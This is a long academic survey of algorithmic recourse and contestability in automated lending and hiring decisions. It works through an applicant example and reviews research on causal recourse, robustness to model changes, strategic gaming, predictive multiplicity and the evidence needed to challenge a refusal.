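A lender rarely knows the true causal equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that a lender without these equations generally cannot guarantee recourse, however much data it has, unless the action has no side effects.

An example from Plečko and colleagues shows why. In everyday terms, suppose test scores average 0 among people who haven't taken a training course and 1 among people who have, with the same spread in both groups. The course might add one point to everyone's score, or it might reverse the ranking, so that someone half a point above average without the course would be half a point below average with it. Both accounts predict the same data, even in a randomized trial, because a trial never shows the same person's result both with and without the course. If the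 pass mark is 1, someone who scores 0.5 without the course would score 1.5 with it and pass under the first account, but would score 0.5 again and fail under the second.

Karimi and colleagues offer two ways to give useful advice without a guarantee. One considers a whole range of equations that fit the data and requires a safety margin. If *h* is now the model's estimated chance that the applicant is a good risk, and the lender normally approves at 0.5, the action must satisfy:

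average of *h* ≥ 0.5 + *γ* × standard deviation of *h*

A larger *γ* makes the advice safer but more demanding. The other method estimates the average effect of an action on people who resemble the applicant in features the action cannot affect. It requires fewer assumptions about the equations, but usually recommends larger changes because they have to work for the whole group.

Both methods were tested on simulated loan applicants. When the lender used a simple logistic regression, advice from a single fitted linear causal model worked for only 19% of applicants. Advice with the safety margin worked for all of them, but required changes about 14% larger than with perfect knowledge. Advice based on similar people worked for up to 94% and required changes about 50% larger. The 19% was an extreme result, since the same linear causal model succeeded 94% of the time against a different type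 of lending model, but a lender could not have known in advance which result it would get.

Both methods still require a causal graph, which shows which features affect which others. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that there is only one such graph. In its mortgage example, it is impossible to tell from the data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder action that sets both savings and debt works under either.

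Their strict method accepts only actions that work under every graph that fits the data, and gives no advice if there are none. Their looser method accepts actions that work under a chosen share of the graphs. They compared the two on 1,000 simulated people with 20 features and 20 candidate graphs, requiring the looser method's actions to work under 80% of the graphs.

| | Strict | Looser |
|---|---|---|
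| People who received advice | 341 | 436 |
| Advice that would have worked | 251 | 184 |
| Advice that would have failed | 90 | 252 |

The looser method advised more people but helped fewer. All 436 of its recommendations passed its own final check, so a lender that relied on the check would not have noticed the problem. Someone who might spend two years following a recommendation is better off with none than with one that will probably fail. The problem was much smaller in a loan simulation where people could change their savings directly. The strict method advised about 94% of applicants in that simulation, and nearly all of its advice would have worked.

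Searching separately for each applicant can be slow. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes an alternative called CARMA, which trains a neural network to choose the features each person should act on. When CARMA measures the effort required, it counts only the changes people make themselves, not their side effects. But it learns its causal model from data, so it is still uncertain which model is right.

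### When a person's circumstances change

Causal methods usually assume that everything unrecorded about a person stays the same between applications. Plečko and colleagues question this with the example of a student who fails an exam and can go to office hours before retaking it. The score depends on attendance, ability, stress and sleep. The student scored 0 and needs 1, and attendance adds one point. If nothing else changes, the student will certainly pass. Ability probably will stay the same, but stress and sleep vary from week to week, and accounting for that variation lowers the chance of passing to one half.

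A lender can estimate such chances from ordinary data if the link between the two attempts takes a particular mathematical form. With records of the same people before and after they followed advice, the lender can test that assumption, or learn the effects directly if it is wrong. Lenders are well placed to collect these records because some refused applicants apply again.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) also models how an action affects the outcome that the score predicts, such as repayment, but assumes that the causal model is known. These calculations all concern the applicant, but the lender's requirements can also change. Jabbari (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* that if many people follow their advice while competing for a limited number of places, the score they need can rise.

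## Does following the advice lead to approval?

Advice about recourse is a prediction, and it can be wrong in two ways. Ana's lender tells her to repay her debt and stay in her job for two more years, but her score may still be below the threshold then, or reaching the threshold may no longer be enough for approval.

### No change would be enough

Some refusals are fixed, meaning that nothing the person can do would change them. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this called recourse verification. The test lists every version of the person's file that their available actions could produce, known as the reachable set, and runs the model on each one. If the model refuses them all, the person has no recourse.

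In the earlier case, Ana can't raise her income and can wait only one year. She could owe $20,000, $10,000 or nothing, and have one or two years in her job, so she has six reachable files. Their scores are 0, 3, 6, 2, 5 and 8, so the lender would refuse them all. Unlike Ustun and colleagues' integer program, recourse verification needs only the model's decisions, so it can be used with any model to prove that every reachable file would be refused.

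Reachable sets grow exponentially with the number of features. Kothari and colleagues keep them manageable by dividing the features into groups that can change independently. If the list of reachable points is still incomplete, one approved point proves that the person has recourse, but finding only refused points doesn't prove that they have none. The method also requires features with discrete values, so a lender would have to sort incomes into bands.

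Recourse can also be confirmed without querying the model. Suppose 5% of the good borrowers in a dataset have files that Ana could reach. Any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 5% of the good borrowers must approve at least one of those files, so Ana has recourse.

Kothari and colleagues tested three types of model on three credit datasets. The table gives the share of refused people who had no recourse. XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees.

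| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans (5,842 people) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit (1,000) | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268) | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

These figures are minimums because they reflect only limits that apply to everyone, such as the fact that no one can get younger. An audit of this kind can show that a model leaves some people with no way to gain approval, but it cannot show that everyone else has one.

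Ordinary recourse tools often hide the problem by giving impossible advice. DiCE, a widely used tool for generating counterfactuals, gave impossible advice to 42.1% of the people whom the XGBoost model refused a home equity loan. The integer program gave it to 41.1% of those whom the logistic regression refused. Both tools can enforce limits on one feature at a time but miss limits that connect several features. For example, they might recommend three more years of credit history while leaving the applicant's age unchanged.

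A lender can leave fewer people without recourse by comparing models before choosing one. The XGBoost and random forest models for home equity loans were about equally accurate, but the random forest left many more people without recourse. Training choices may matter as much as the type of model. Cheon and colleagues later used the same data and got exactly the same figures as Kothari and colleagues for the other two model types, but their XGBoost model left 53.1% of refused people without recourse.

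Refusals that applicants have no way to change can also perpetuate themselves, because someone who never gets a loan cannot build the repayment record that might show the lender its model was wrong.

### The listed reasons lead nowhere

Lenders often use SHAP or LIME to choose the reasons given in an adverse action notice. Both methods score how much each feature contributed to a decision. SHAP uses cooperative game theory to divide the prediction among the features, while LIME fits a simpler model that approximates the original for cases similar to the applicant's. Cheon and colleagues used both methods to list four features for each refused applicant in the same three datasets, then checked whether changing any one of those features could lead to approval.

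The table gives the share of lists that contained no such feature when the lender used logistic regression.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 92.7% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| German credit | 91.7% | 100.0% | 65.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 65.5% | 46.8% | 33.1% |

Even a perfect list of features would not have helped many of these people win approval. Among those refused a home equity loan, only 41.0% could have won approval by changing one feature, while 36.8% needed to change several together. SHAP gave a useful feature to just over half of the people who could have won approval by changing one, and LIME to fewer than a fifth. Removing features that nobody can change helped only a little.

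Knowing which feature to change may still not be enough to get approved. In a second test, Cheon and colleagues kept features such as income as exact amounts and examined 23,459 people whom an XGBoost model had refused. They tried up to 500 values for each changeable feature. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, refused them at 55%, and approved them again at anything below about 50%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month and could get approved only by earning at least $581 less. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists included a feature that would lead to approval at any value past some threshold in the direction people would expect.

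These results don't show that SHAP and LIME give false reasons. Missed payments are the main reason for Ana's refusal. A lender that instead listed things she could change more easily might break the law, even if its advice was good.

### The model changes

Ana's easiest plan brings her to exactly 10 points. If the lender has raised its threshold to 12 by the time she reapplies, it will refuse her again, after she has spent two years and $20,000. To reach 12, she would also have needed to earn $5,000 more, which would have raised the effort her plan required from 5 units to 7.

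Robust recourse builds in a margin of this kind from the start. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, look for advice that performs best against the worst change the lender might make. If *θ*₀ stands for the model's current weights, the problem is:

min over *x′*, max over *θ* within distance *α* of *θ*₀: loss(*f*_θ(*x′*)) + *λ* × cost(*x*, *x′*)

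The loss is high when the changed model is unlikely to approve the new file *x′*, and *λ* sets the weight of effort relative to the loss.

How much Ana must do to be safe depends on which changes the lender might make. Suppose its weights could change by a total of 0.5. The worst outcome for Ana would be a cut in the weight on income, her largest feature, which would lower her score by 2 points. She would need about $5,700 of extra income to be safe, and her plan would take about 7.3 units of effort. If every weight could change by 0.5 at once, she would need about $12,900, and the plan would take about 10.1 units, twice the effort of the original plan.

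When the total change to a linear model's weights is limited, the worst case always changes a single weight. Kyaw and colleagues therefore consider each weight in turn, solve a simpler problem for an increase and a decrease, and keep the best answer. They tested the method on two lending datasets, using a measure that combines effort with the risk of refusal. With logistic regression, allowing every weight to change at once made this measure 14% to 210% worse. An older method, ROAR, was 21% to 2,500% worse than theirs even when it guarded against the same changes. These percentages compare robust methods with one another, so they do not measure how much harder robust advice is to follow than ordinary advice. For neural networks, no method guaranteed approval after the worst change.

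Robust advice may also be harder on minorities. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) point out that advice is safest if it leads to a file that resembles those of many successful applicants and few unsuccessful ones, because any accurate model is likely to approve such a file. These files tend to reflect how the majority lives. For example, an employer's safest advice to a self-taught programmer may be to get a degree, even if the programmer could qualify another way. In simulations on dozens of datasets, when advice survived model updates more often, the burden of refusal and recourse generally differed more between groups.

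Ganesh and colleagues propose that the lender share the work. When it updates its model, it could train several that are about equally accurate and use the one that honours the most past advice. If a person's advice has a probability *p* of surviving with a randomly chosen model, the probability that at least one of *k* models honours it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With three models, a probability of 50% rises to 87.5%, but one of 5% rises only to about 14%. The formula applies to one person at a time. If Ana and another applicant both follow their advice, but one model would approve only Ana and another would approve only the other applicant, the lender has to reject one of them. In the simulations, choosing the best of 10 models preserved more of the advice than using a random one, and choosing from 100 preserved more still, but some advice still failed.

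A lender could also promise to approve anyone who follows the advice in its letter by a certain date. That would protect Ana completely, but the lender would risk lending to people whom the new model rates as unlikely to repay. The lender can bear that risk better than Ana can, since it decides when to change the model and can spread its losses over many loans.

### The applicant's circumstances change

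Advice can fail even if the model stays the same. Suppose Ana repays $20,000 as advised but has to borrow another $10,000 because her rent goes up. She finishes with $10,000 of debt and 7 points.

In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) study this problem with causal models in which people's features follow trends. They show that methods that allow for uncertainty about a person's current features can still fail, because they don't account for how those features will change. In their simulations, advice failed more often as the trends grew stronger. They also prove that no method can guarantee the best advice for a particular individual unless the future is completely predictable.

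Their solution is to forecast how the features of people like the applicant will change and choose an action that should lead to approval at a given future date. For Ana, that might mean repaying $30,000. The method depends on the quality of the forecast, so a lender that cannot foresee a rise in rents will give the same advice as before.

### Applicants respond to the model

Applicants also change their behaviour because of the model. Hardt and colleagues formalized this in 2016 as strategic classification. The decision-maker chooses a rule, and each person then decides whether approval is worth the cost of meeting it. A person with file *x* chooses the new file *x′* that maximizes:

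value of the decision on *x′* − cost of changing from *x* to *x′*

If a loan is worth 6 units of effort to Ana, she will carry out a plan that takes 5 but not one that takes 7.

A decision-maker that expects this behaviour can prepare for it, but doing so sometimes harms honest applicants. Suppose anyone can gain 2 points with an easy trick, so the lender raises its threshold from 10 to 12. An honest applicant who scores 11 must now use the trick or be turned away.

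Whether the lender should mind depends on what applicants change. Gaming raises the score without changing the outcome it predicts, while improvement changes both. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer whose model favours software engineers who have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree is a cause of being qualified, because it teaches people to program. GitHub activity is an effect of being qualified, because good programmers tend to post more code, and anyone can fake it with a tool that posts small changes every day.

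Most recourse methods ignore this distinction and recommend whatever gets the applicant approved with the least effort. Improvement-focused causal recourse, which König and others had proposed earlier, instead looks for the easiest action that is likely to make the person qualified. It replaces the usual requirement, that the model probably approve, with:

P(qualified | *x*, do(*a*)) ≥ *t*

Here do(*a*) means that the person carries out action *a*, and *t* is the target probability of success for the advice. If the model is accurate, a person who becomes qualified will usually be approved.

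### Advice that defeats itself

If the employer tells hundreds of rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, many will do so. By the time the employer retrains its model on data that includes them, GitHub activity will no longer indicate skill. The new model may then ignore it and reject the applicants who followed the advice again.

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if it survives this process. Whenever the original model would approve the person's changed file, the retrained one must do so too, however much of the new data comes from people who followed advice. They prove that advice is valid if, for people with identical files, knowing who followed advice would not help predict who is qualified. Assuming that no hidden factor affects several variables at once, there are only two ways this condition can fail:

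- the advice tells people to change an effect, such as GitHub activity
- the model or the recourse method uses an effect to decide whom to advise or what to recommend

The second can be a problem even if all the advice is to get a degree. In a simplified example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and all of them are active on GitHub. Among applicants without a degree, 45% are qualified, and only those are active. The employer rejects everyone who has neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and they all then get degrees and become active. The degree makes only about 18% of them qualified, but they now have the same profile as the original graduates. If they make up a fifth of the data used for retraining, the share of people with that profile who are qualified falls to about 43%. An employer that requires at least a 50% chance that an applicant is qualified will then reject everyone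 with a degree, including graduates it would have accepted before.

Improvement-focused advice is guaranteed to keep working under either of two further conditions. The first is that the unrecorded influences on a person are drawn afresh before the person reapplies, as daily mood might be. The second is that these influences stay the same and combine in a simple enough way, as in many common linear models. Neither condition guarantees this for counterfactual explanations or ordinary causal recourse, because they may tell people to change effects rather than causes.

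The researchers then tested the three approaches on five kinds of artificial data and on a model of college grades fitted to real data. After retraining, acceptance fell sharply among people who had followed counterfactual or ordinary causal advice, by nearly 80% in the college example. It did not fall in any of the tests among people who had followed improvement-focused advice. The size of the difference partly reflects the design, because the researchers made effects easier to change than causes, so the other two methods always recommended changing the effect. If studying were easier than faking GitHub activity, all three methods might have recommended studying.

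Ana's plan may have the same weakness. Time in a job might cause people to repay, or it might just be a sign that they are reliable. If it is only a sign and many refused applicants stay in bad jobs to please the lender, time in a job will become a weaker predictor of repayment. If its weight then falls from 2 to 1, Ana will score 7 after completing her plan. To give her improvement-focused advice, the lender would have to know which explanation is correct, and it may not be able to tell from ordinary lending data.

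### There are too few places

Advice that truly improves people can still fail to get them approved if the decision-maker has a limited number of places. Suppose a lender can fund four of ten applicants and the fourth-highest score is 10. It advises the six it refused to reach 10, and they all do. Three applicants score more than 10, which leaves one loan for the seven people tied at 10. Each has a one-in-seven chance, including the person who originally came fourth.

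Jabbari tested this with four real datasets and two artificial ones. Advice based on the old threshold took effort to follow but barely increased the share of refused people who were later accepted. Jabbari instead proposes predicting how the threshold will move, then choosing whom to advise and what score they should aim for. Personal targets achieved the highest acceptance rates but often required much more effort. In one test on income data, letting people make larger changes raised acceptance among those originally refused from 9.6% to 51.4%. A single target for everyone achieved about the same rate with just over half the effort.

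The method can save people wasted effort by not advising those who are unlikely to succeed, but it can select people unequally. In a test on another income dataset, it advised 83.9% of the men who could have reached the old threshold and 66.7% of the women who could have. The method also measures success only among people who were originally refused. If the number of places is fixed, each of them who gets in displaces someone else, and the method doesn't count that person's loss.

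Coordinating advice could help when there are several lenders. Suppose Ana could qualify at Lender A for 2 units of effort or at Lender B for 3, while another applicant, Ben, could qualify at A for 2 or at B for 8. Separate advice would send both to A. If A can approve only one of them, sending Ben to A and Ana to B takes less effort in total. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, treat this as a matching problem. They measure the gap between the best feasible arrangement and one in which everybody gets their easiest option, and calculate how moving capacity between lenders could narrow it.

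This requires a central planner who knows what every applicant would have to do to satisfy every lender. A university system might be able to appoint one, but competing banks have little reason to share that information or give up customers, and competition law might not let them. If there are fewer places than applicants, some applicants will miss out even with a planner.

### Is a counterfactual the best form of advice?

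*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested how well different kinds of explanation help people plan around circumstances that the model doesn't account for.

In the experiment, online participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been turned down for internships. Each student had a rating of zero to five stars in four skills, and each course added one star. Participants chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. They earned a bonus if the student would then succeed, and a bigger one if the student would finish sooner. Every participant completed some tasks with a counterfactual, which was a set of ratings that would have won the internship, and others with "reason codes", which listed the three most important skills in order. In half of the tasks, following the counterfactual exactly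 would take three semesters, although a two-semester plan existed.

Success rates were similar, at 78.5% with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes. But when the timetable conflicted with the counterfactual, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes. Participants tended to copy the counterfactual, whereas those given the ranked list of reason codes looked for courses that fitted the timetable. Still, 74% said they preferred the counterfactual.

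The researchers then tried to improve on reason codes. Bar charts showing how much each skill mattered did not help. Two counterfactuals raised the success rate to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for reason codes. But when neither counterfactual fitted the timetable, plans again took longer, at 2.95 semesters compared with 2.36.

These reason codes were more useful than those in a typical refusal letter. Students could improve all four skills, a higher rating always helped, and the list ranked the skills by how much each extra star was worth. American lenders usually rank features by how far the applicant fell short, and Cheon and colleagues found that applicants cannot change many of these features. The study supports telling people which changes count most, but it is weaker evidence for the adverse action notices that lenders send now.

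### Does the risk of gaming justify secrecy?

Upadhyay and colleagues never showed participants the full rule, because institutions say that applicants would use it to game the system. Several counterfactuals can reveal a lot about a model, including superficial changes that raise a score. Gaming is a serious concern in some settings, such as content moderation. Kothari and colleagues note that a moderation system should sometimes make decisions that people cannot change, because otherwise malicious users could alter a harmful post just enough to get it through.

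One reply is that a feature people can easily game is a flaw in the model. If posting meaningless code improves an applicant's chances, the employer should stop rewarding it. Secrecy is also an unreliable defence, because people can game a model without seeing it, for example by copying successful applicants. Those with well-informed friends or paid advisers will find the tricks first.

That reply goes too far if it means removing every such feature. König and colleagues acknowledge that a model that doesn't use effects as features may be much less accurate, and less accurate decisions harm applicants too. An employer might reasonably keep GitHub activity in its model without revealing how much it counts. The case for secrecy is much weaker for debt or income. A lender that can verify these figures has little to fear from people who reduce their debts or earn more, because those changes generally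 improve their ability to repay.

Gaming is also a risk only with features that people can change or fake. Ana can't go back and make a missed payment on time, so she couldn't game the system if she were told the dates, amounts and creditors behind the two entries in her file. She could use those details to show that the entries belong to someone else.

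## What would show that a decision was wrong?

To get her refusal reversed, Ana needs evidence that the lender itself should accept. Freiesleben and colleagues try to work out what that evidence could be. They judge decision-makers by goals the decision-makers have already adopted, because most disputes never reach a court and the two sides have to negotiate. A lender that wants to lend to people who will repay has a reason to listen if Ana can show that she will repay.

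### Two standards of correctness

Let *y* be 1 if Ana would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. Let *x* be her true features, *p*(*x*) the true share of people with those features who repay, and *τ* the lender's threshold. The paper's two senses of a wrong refusal each compare the lender's actual decision with a correct one:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve Ana if *y* = 1.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if *p*(*x*) > *τ*.
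- The actual decision is to approve her if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is what her file says.

Suppose a lender approves only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and 70% of people with Ana's true features repay. Refusing all of them is correct given the evidence, but wrong for the 70 in every 100 who would have repaid.

Nobody can check either standard directly. The lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid, and it can only estimate *p*(*x*) using the model Ana is disputing.

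### Why an odd explanation is not enough

Many scholars have hoped that explanations would expose mistakes by clashing with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a clash in a model they trained on German credit data. The model rejected an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382, even though asking for more money should not make a loan easier to get.

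Even so, the applicant cannot conclude that the refusal was wrong. If two almost identical people deserve the same decision and the model gives them different ones, one of those decisions must be wrong, but it may be the approval.

A simplified version of the paper's counterexample shows how. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, but its model doubles every chance below that. The model rates an applicant with a true chance of 20% at 40%, so the lender refuses them. It rates a similar applicant with a true chance of 26% at 52%, so the lender approves them. The first applicant could correctly cite the second as proof of an error, but the lender should have refused both.

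Similar people also don't always deserve the same decision, because any threshold separates people who are almost alike. Even with a perfect model, Ana's lender would refuse someone who scores 9.9 and approve someone who scores 10.

LIME, which approximates the model near a person's file, proves even less. It gave the German applicant's requested amount a positive weight, although larger loans are expected to be riskier. If that expectation is right and the approximation is close enough, the model's probability must be wrong for some applicant with a similar file. But a wrong probability may still lead to the right decision. If the approval threshold is 50%, a model that gives a borrower an 80% chance of repaying will correctly approve them even if the true chance is 60%.

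A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision. One of the paper's models refused all 83 people in its training data who had a low checking-account rating and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. The paper compares this with a rule of thumb that people with good savings should get such loans. The rule applied to ten of the 83. If the rule is correct, an applicant with good savings can use it to prove the refusal wrong and doesn't need the anchor. For any other applicant, the anchor shows only that the model is wrong about somebody similar.

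These clashes can still help reveal a faulty model. The model that favored the larger loan was a decision tree that the researchers had allowed to overfit its training data. It was right for 68% of test applicants, while approving everyone would have been right for 70%. The odd explanation was a sign of a model that no lender should use, but it is weaker evidence that any particular refusal was wrong.

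### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally accurate models give different decisions about the same person. Suppose the lender could have produced any of ten equally accurate models, depending on arbitrary choices such as a random seed. Four would approve Ana and six would refuse her.

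Only one of those decisions is epistemically correct. If it is approval, six models are wrong about her, and if it is refusal, four are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong:

*θ* = min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4

This assumes that Ana's file is accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. Ten models also give only a rough estimate, and another ten might split two to eight.

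The figure describes the process of picking a model, though it is easy to misread as the chance that Ana's refusal was wrong. If refusing her is correct, all six models that refuse her are correct. The figure also doesn't account for whether the lender's own model approves or refuses her. If nine of the ten models would approve Ana and the lender happened to pick the tenth, *θ* falls to 0.1, although her case against the refusal looks much stronger. It would be more useful for her to know how many models approve her and how many refuse.

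Unanimous models can also be wrong. All ten would use the same two missed payments in Ana's file and might refuse her because of them. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. A split vote therefore seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it.

How often models disagree depends on the data and on which models count as equally good. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, calculate a "conflict ratio" with the same formula as *θ*. They trained 500 models on data about criminal defendants whom courts had scored with COMPAS, the tool in Loomis's case. For 48% of the people, at least one model disagreed with the others. An exhaustive search that found more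 than two million models raised the figure only to 52%.

A few hundred models may be enough to show where models conflict, if their training data varies. In a test on artificial data, half of the cases were pure toss-ups. Ten thousand models trained on identical data missed much of the conflict, while 200 trained on different samples found close to the true amount. But some of the tests treated models as comparable even if they were ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, so a lender could fairly reply that such a model is not as good as its own.

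The researchers argue that the AI Act already expects developers to document accuracy for specific persons. They want developers to give organizations a tool that measures conflict in each case, so that a human can review the doubtful ones. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the organizations' current duties. Ana would still have to get this information from the lender, which would also be the one to receive it.

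Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement. They built 78 models to predict reoffending among people leaving prison in Catalonia, where officials have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. The models weighted features quite differently, but all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. Most of the disagreement concerned people near the threshold. Singh and Castillo kept only models that were nearly as accurate as the best one and had similar error rates across groups, which may explain some of the agreement.

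One paper proposes giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of its models produces, and describes this as a built-in appeal. Compared with the paper's basic models, this policy cut the share of non-reoffenders labelled as likely to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17.0% to 31.1%.

They defend this trade-off by arguing that doubt should favour the prisoner when the decision is punitive. A lender that copied the policy would approve any applicant whom at least one model approved. The policy is harder to defend in lending, because a refusal is not a punishment and a default can hurt the borrower as well as the lender. The result would also depend on how many models the lender trained, since each extra model could add approvals but not remove them.

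A lender might instead try to make its models agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes ways to correct conflicting predictions, which trade some accuracy for less disagreement. Ana could then no longer point to a split vote, but the decision about her would not necessarily be more accurate.

### When the file is wrong

Ana's best evidence is her own file. To show that the refusal was epistemically wrong, she has to prove what her true features are and show that the model would approve them. Removing one missed payment raises her score from 0 to 6, and removing both raises it to 12. She should dispute both together, because if she disputes them separately and the lender reconsiders after the first correction, it will refuse her again, and she may conclude that the error made no difference.

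This argument is hard for the lender to rebut because it relies on the model being right. The lender could answer that the model misjudges people with files like Ana's corrected one, but it would have to explain why it relies on the model for everyone else. Ana can make this argument without understanding the model's weights or criticizing anyone's statistics.

Someone contesting a decision has to know what is in their file, and counterfactual explanations are an unreliable way to find out. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose mortgage application is refused because the bank's records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it happened to include that ratio and gave a target she had already met. The bank could have found the error more easily by asking her to check her record.

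Such a check would catch Ana's missed payments and Aisha's outdated debts. If the bank had the right figures but used the wrong formula, Aisha would also need to see the ratio it had calculated.

### When the model left something out

The remaining kind is overruling evidence, meaning facts that were not in the model's input but would change the decision. A student whom software flags for cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. Ana might have a relative willing to guarantee the loan. In these cases the model may have assessed the recorded features correctly, but those features were incomplete.

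Freiesleben and colleagues base this on an old principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that, with the best possible predictions, considering more features cannot increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The proof works for a threshold of 50% but fails for stricter ones. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and 94 of 100 similar applicants would repay. The lender approves them all and makes six mistakes. A new feature divides the applicants into two groups of 50. Everyone in the first group would repay, but only 44 people in the second would. The second group's repayment rate is 88%, so the lender refuses everyone in it and makes 44 mistakes.

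If the lender's 90% threshold reflects its priorities, it considers one default as bad as nine wrongful refusals. By that measure, the evidence is still worth having, because it reduces the lender's losses from 54 to 44. But some applicants who would have repaid are worse off because the lender learned more about them, so a duty to consider all the evidence does not always help the person who invokes it.

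Lenders rarely have a model that can estimate how much a guarantor or a stack of drafts should count. The applicant has to argue that the new fact matters, and a person has to judge the argument. Applicants will submit only facts that help them, so a sensible reviewer will ask what else there is to know. Freiesleben and colleagues think decision-makers should be most open to such evidence when the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person.

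An example from Huang and Grote shows how hard it can be to argue that a decision was wrong. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets can cause fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to show that his case is probably among the 5% it gets wrong. His diagnosis undermines the apparent reason for the prediction, but the prediction could still be correct because thalassemia can itself cause anemia and fatigue.

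Some errors leave no evidence. An applicant who looks certain to default may win the lottery and repay the loan, but nobody could have shown on the day of the decision that this would happen.

### What counterfactuals can reveal

Huang and Grote see more value in counterfactuals as evidence of discrimination. Kenji, the applicant whom the employer would have hired if he were white, can object that his race affected the result at all, without showing that the model misjudged his ability. It should not matter that a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got him the job, or that race was not the main reason he was rejected. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical challenges aside, so the two papers are compatible.

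Other cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, the applicant whose personality test counted against him, would have had to show that he would have got an interview with a better score. He would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder caused the low score and was not relevant to the job. An applicant with the same counterfactual but a record of poor health affecting their work would have a weaker case.

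Discrimination can also depend on a combination of features. An employer's model might reject a Black woman, a white woman and a Black man but accept a white man, all with the same record. Someone testing the Black woman's rejection would find this only by changing her race and sex together. Two features with two values each allow three possible changes, and ten such features allow 1,023.

Many models have no field for race, so nobody can test whether changing it would change the decision. A person could test a different ZIP code instead, but they would have to show that ZIP code was a proxy for race.

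Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both contestation and recourse, because people can rarely change the features that expose discrimination.

They ask only that evidence be strong enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify a reversal, so the same evidence can be enough for a review but not for a reversal.

| Evidence | Enough to trigger a review? | Enough to reverse the refusal? |
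|---|---|---|
| A larger loan would have been easier to get | Yes | No |
| A different race would have changed the result | Yes | Possibly, depending on discrimination law |
| Equally good models split four to six | Yes | Not by itself |
| One missed payment is not Ana's | Yes | No, because she still scores only 6 |
| Neither missed payment is Ana's | Yes | Yes, because she scores 12 |
| A relative will guarantee the loan | Yes | If it makes repayment likely enough |

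### Do people with evidence win?

In Stewart's study of 168 disputes, challengers with some access to evidence won 93% of the resolved cases, and those without it won 9%. The disputes took place in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025 and concerned matters such as jobs, housing, credit, benefits and policing.

Stewart recorded full access if the challengers had the input data, the system's outputs, and either its logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant they had only outputs or could see patterns in overall results. A win could be a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Another 48 disputes were still unresolved.

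The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Challengers with access won between 92% and 94% of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access lost. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the argument that a reason is hard to use without evidence to test it.

Challengers in six disputes with online platforms lost even though, by Stewart's coding, they had full access. Stewart attributes these losses to Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

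The comparison between 93% and 9% is fragile, partly because people with strong cases find it easier to get evidence. Stewart also did all the coding alone. Recoding 50 disputes two weeks later gave the same answer about access in 47 of them, which shows consistency but not accuracy. The number of resolved disputes without access also varies within the paper, from 11 in the main table to 13 in another table and 14 (one win and 13 losses) in the full list of cases.

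Some of those losses had little to do with evidence. In three, arbitration clauses kept Uber and Lyft drivers out of court. Three others appear in the paper's text as losses despite access, but in its list as cases without access. The list also leaves out the Houston teachers. They got a favourable settlement after arguing that they could not check their scores, so a lack of access can be the winning argument against a government.

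Stewart's five ways for a challenge to fail each call for a different remedy:

| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The person gets no reason | A duty to explain |
| The person gets a reason but cannot check it | Access to evidence |
| The person has evidence but nowhere to take it | A required route of appeal |
| The reviewer applies no clear standard | Published standards and precedents |
| The person wins but nothing changes | A duty to correct the decision |

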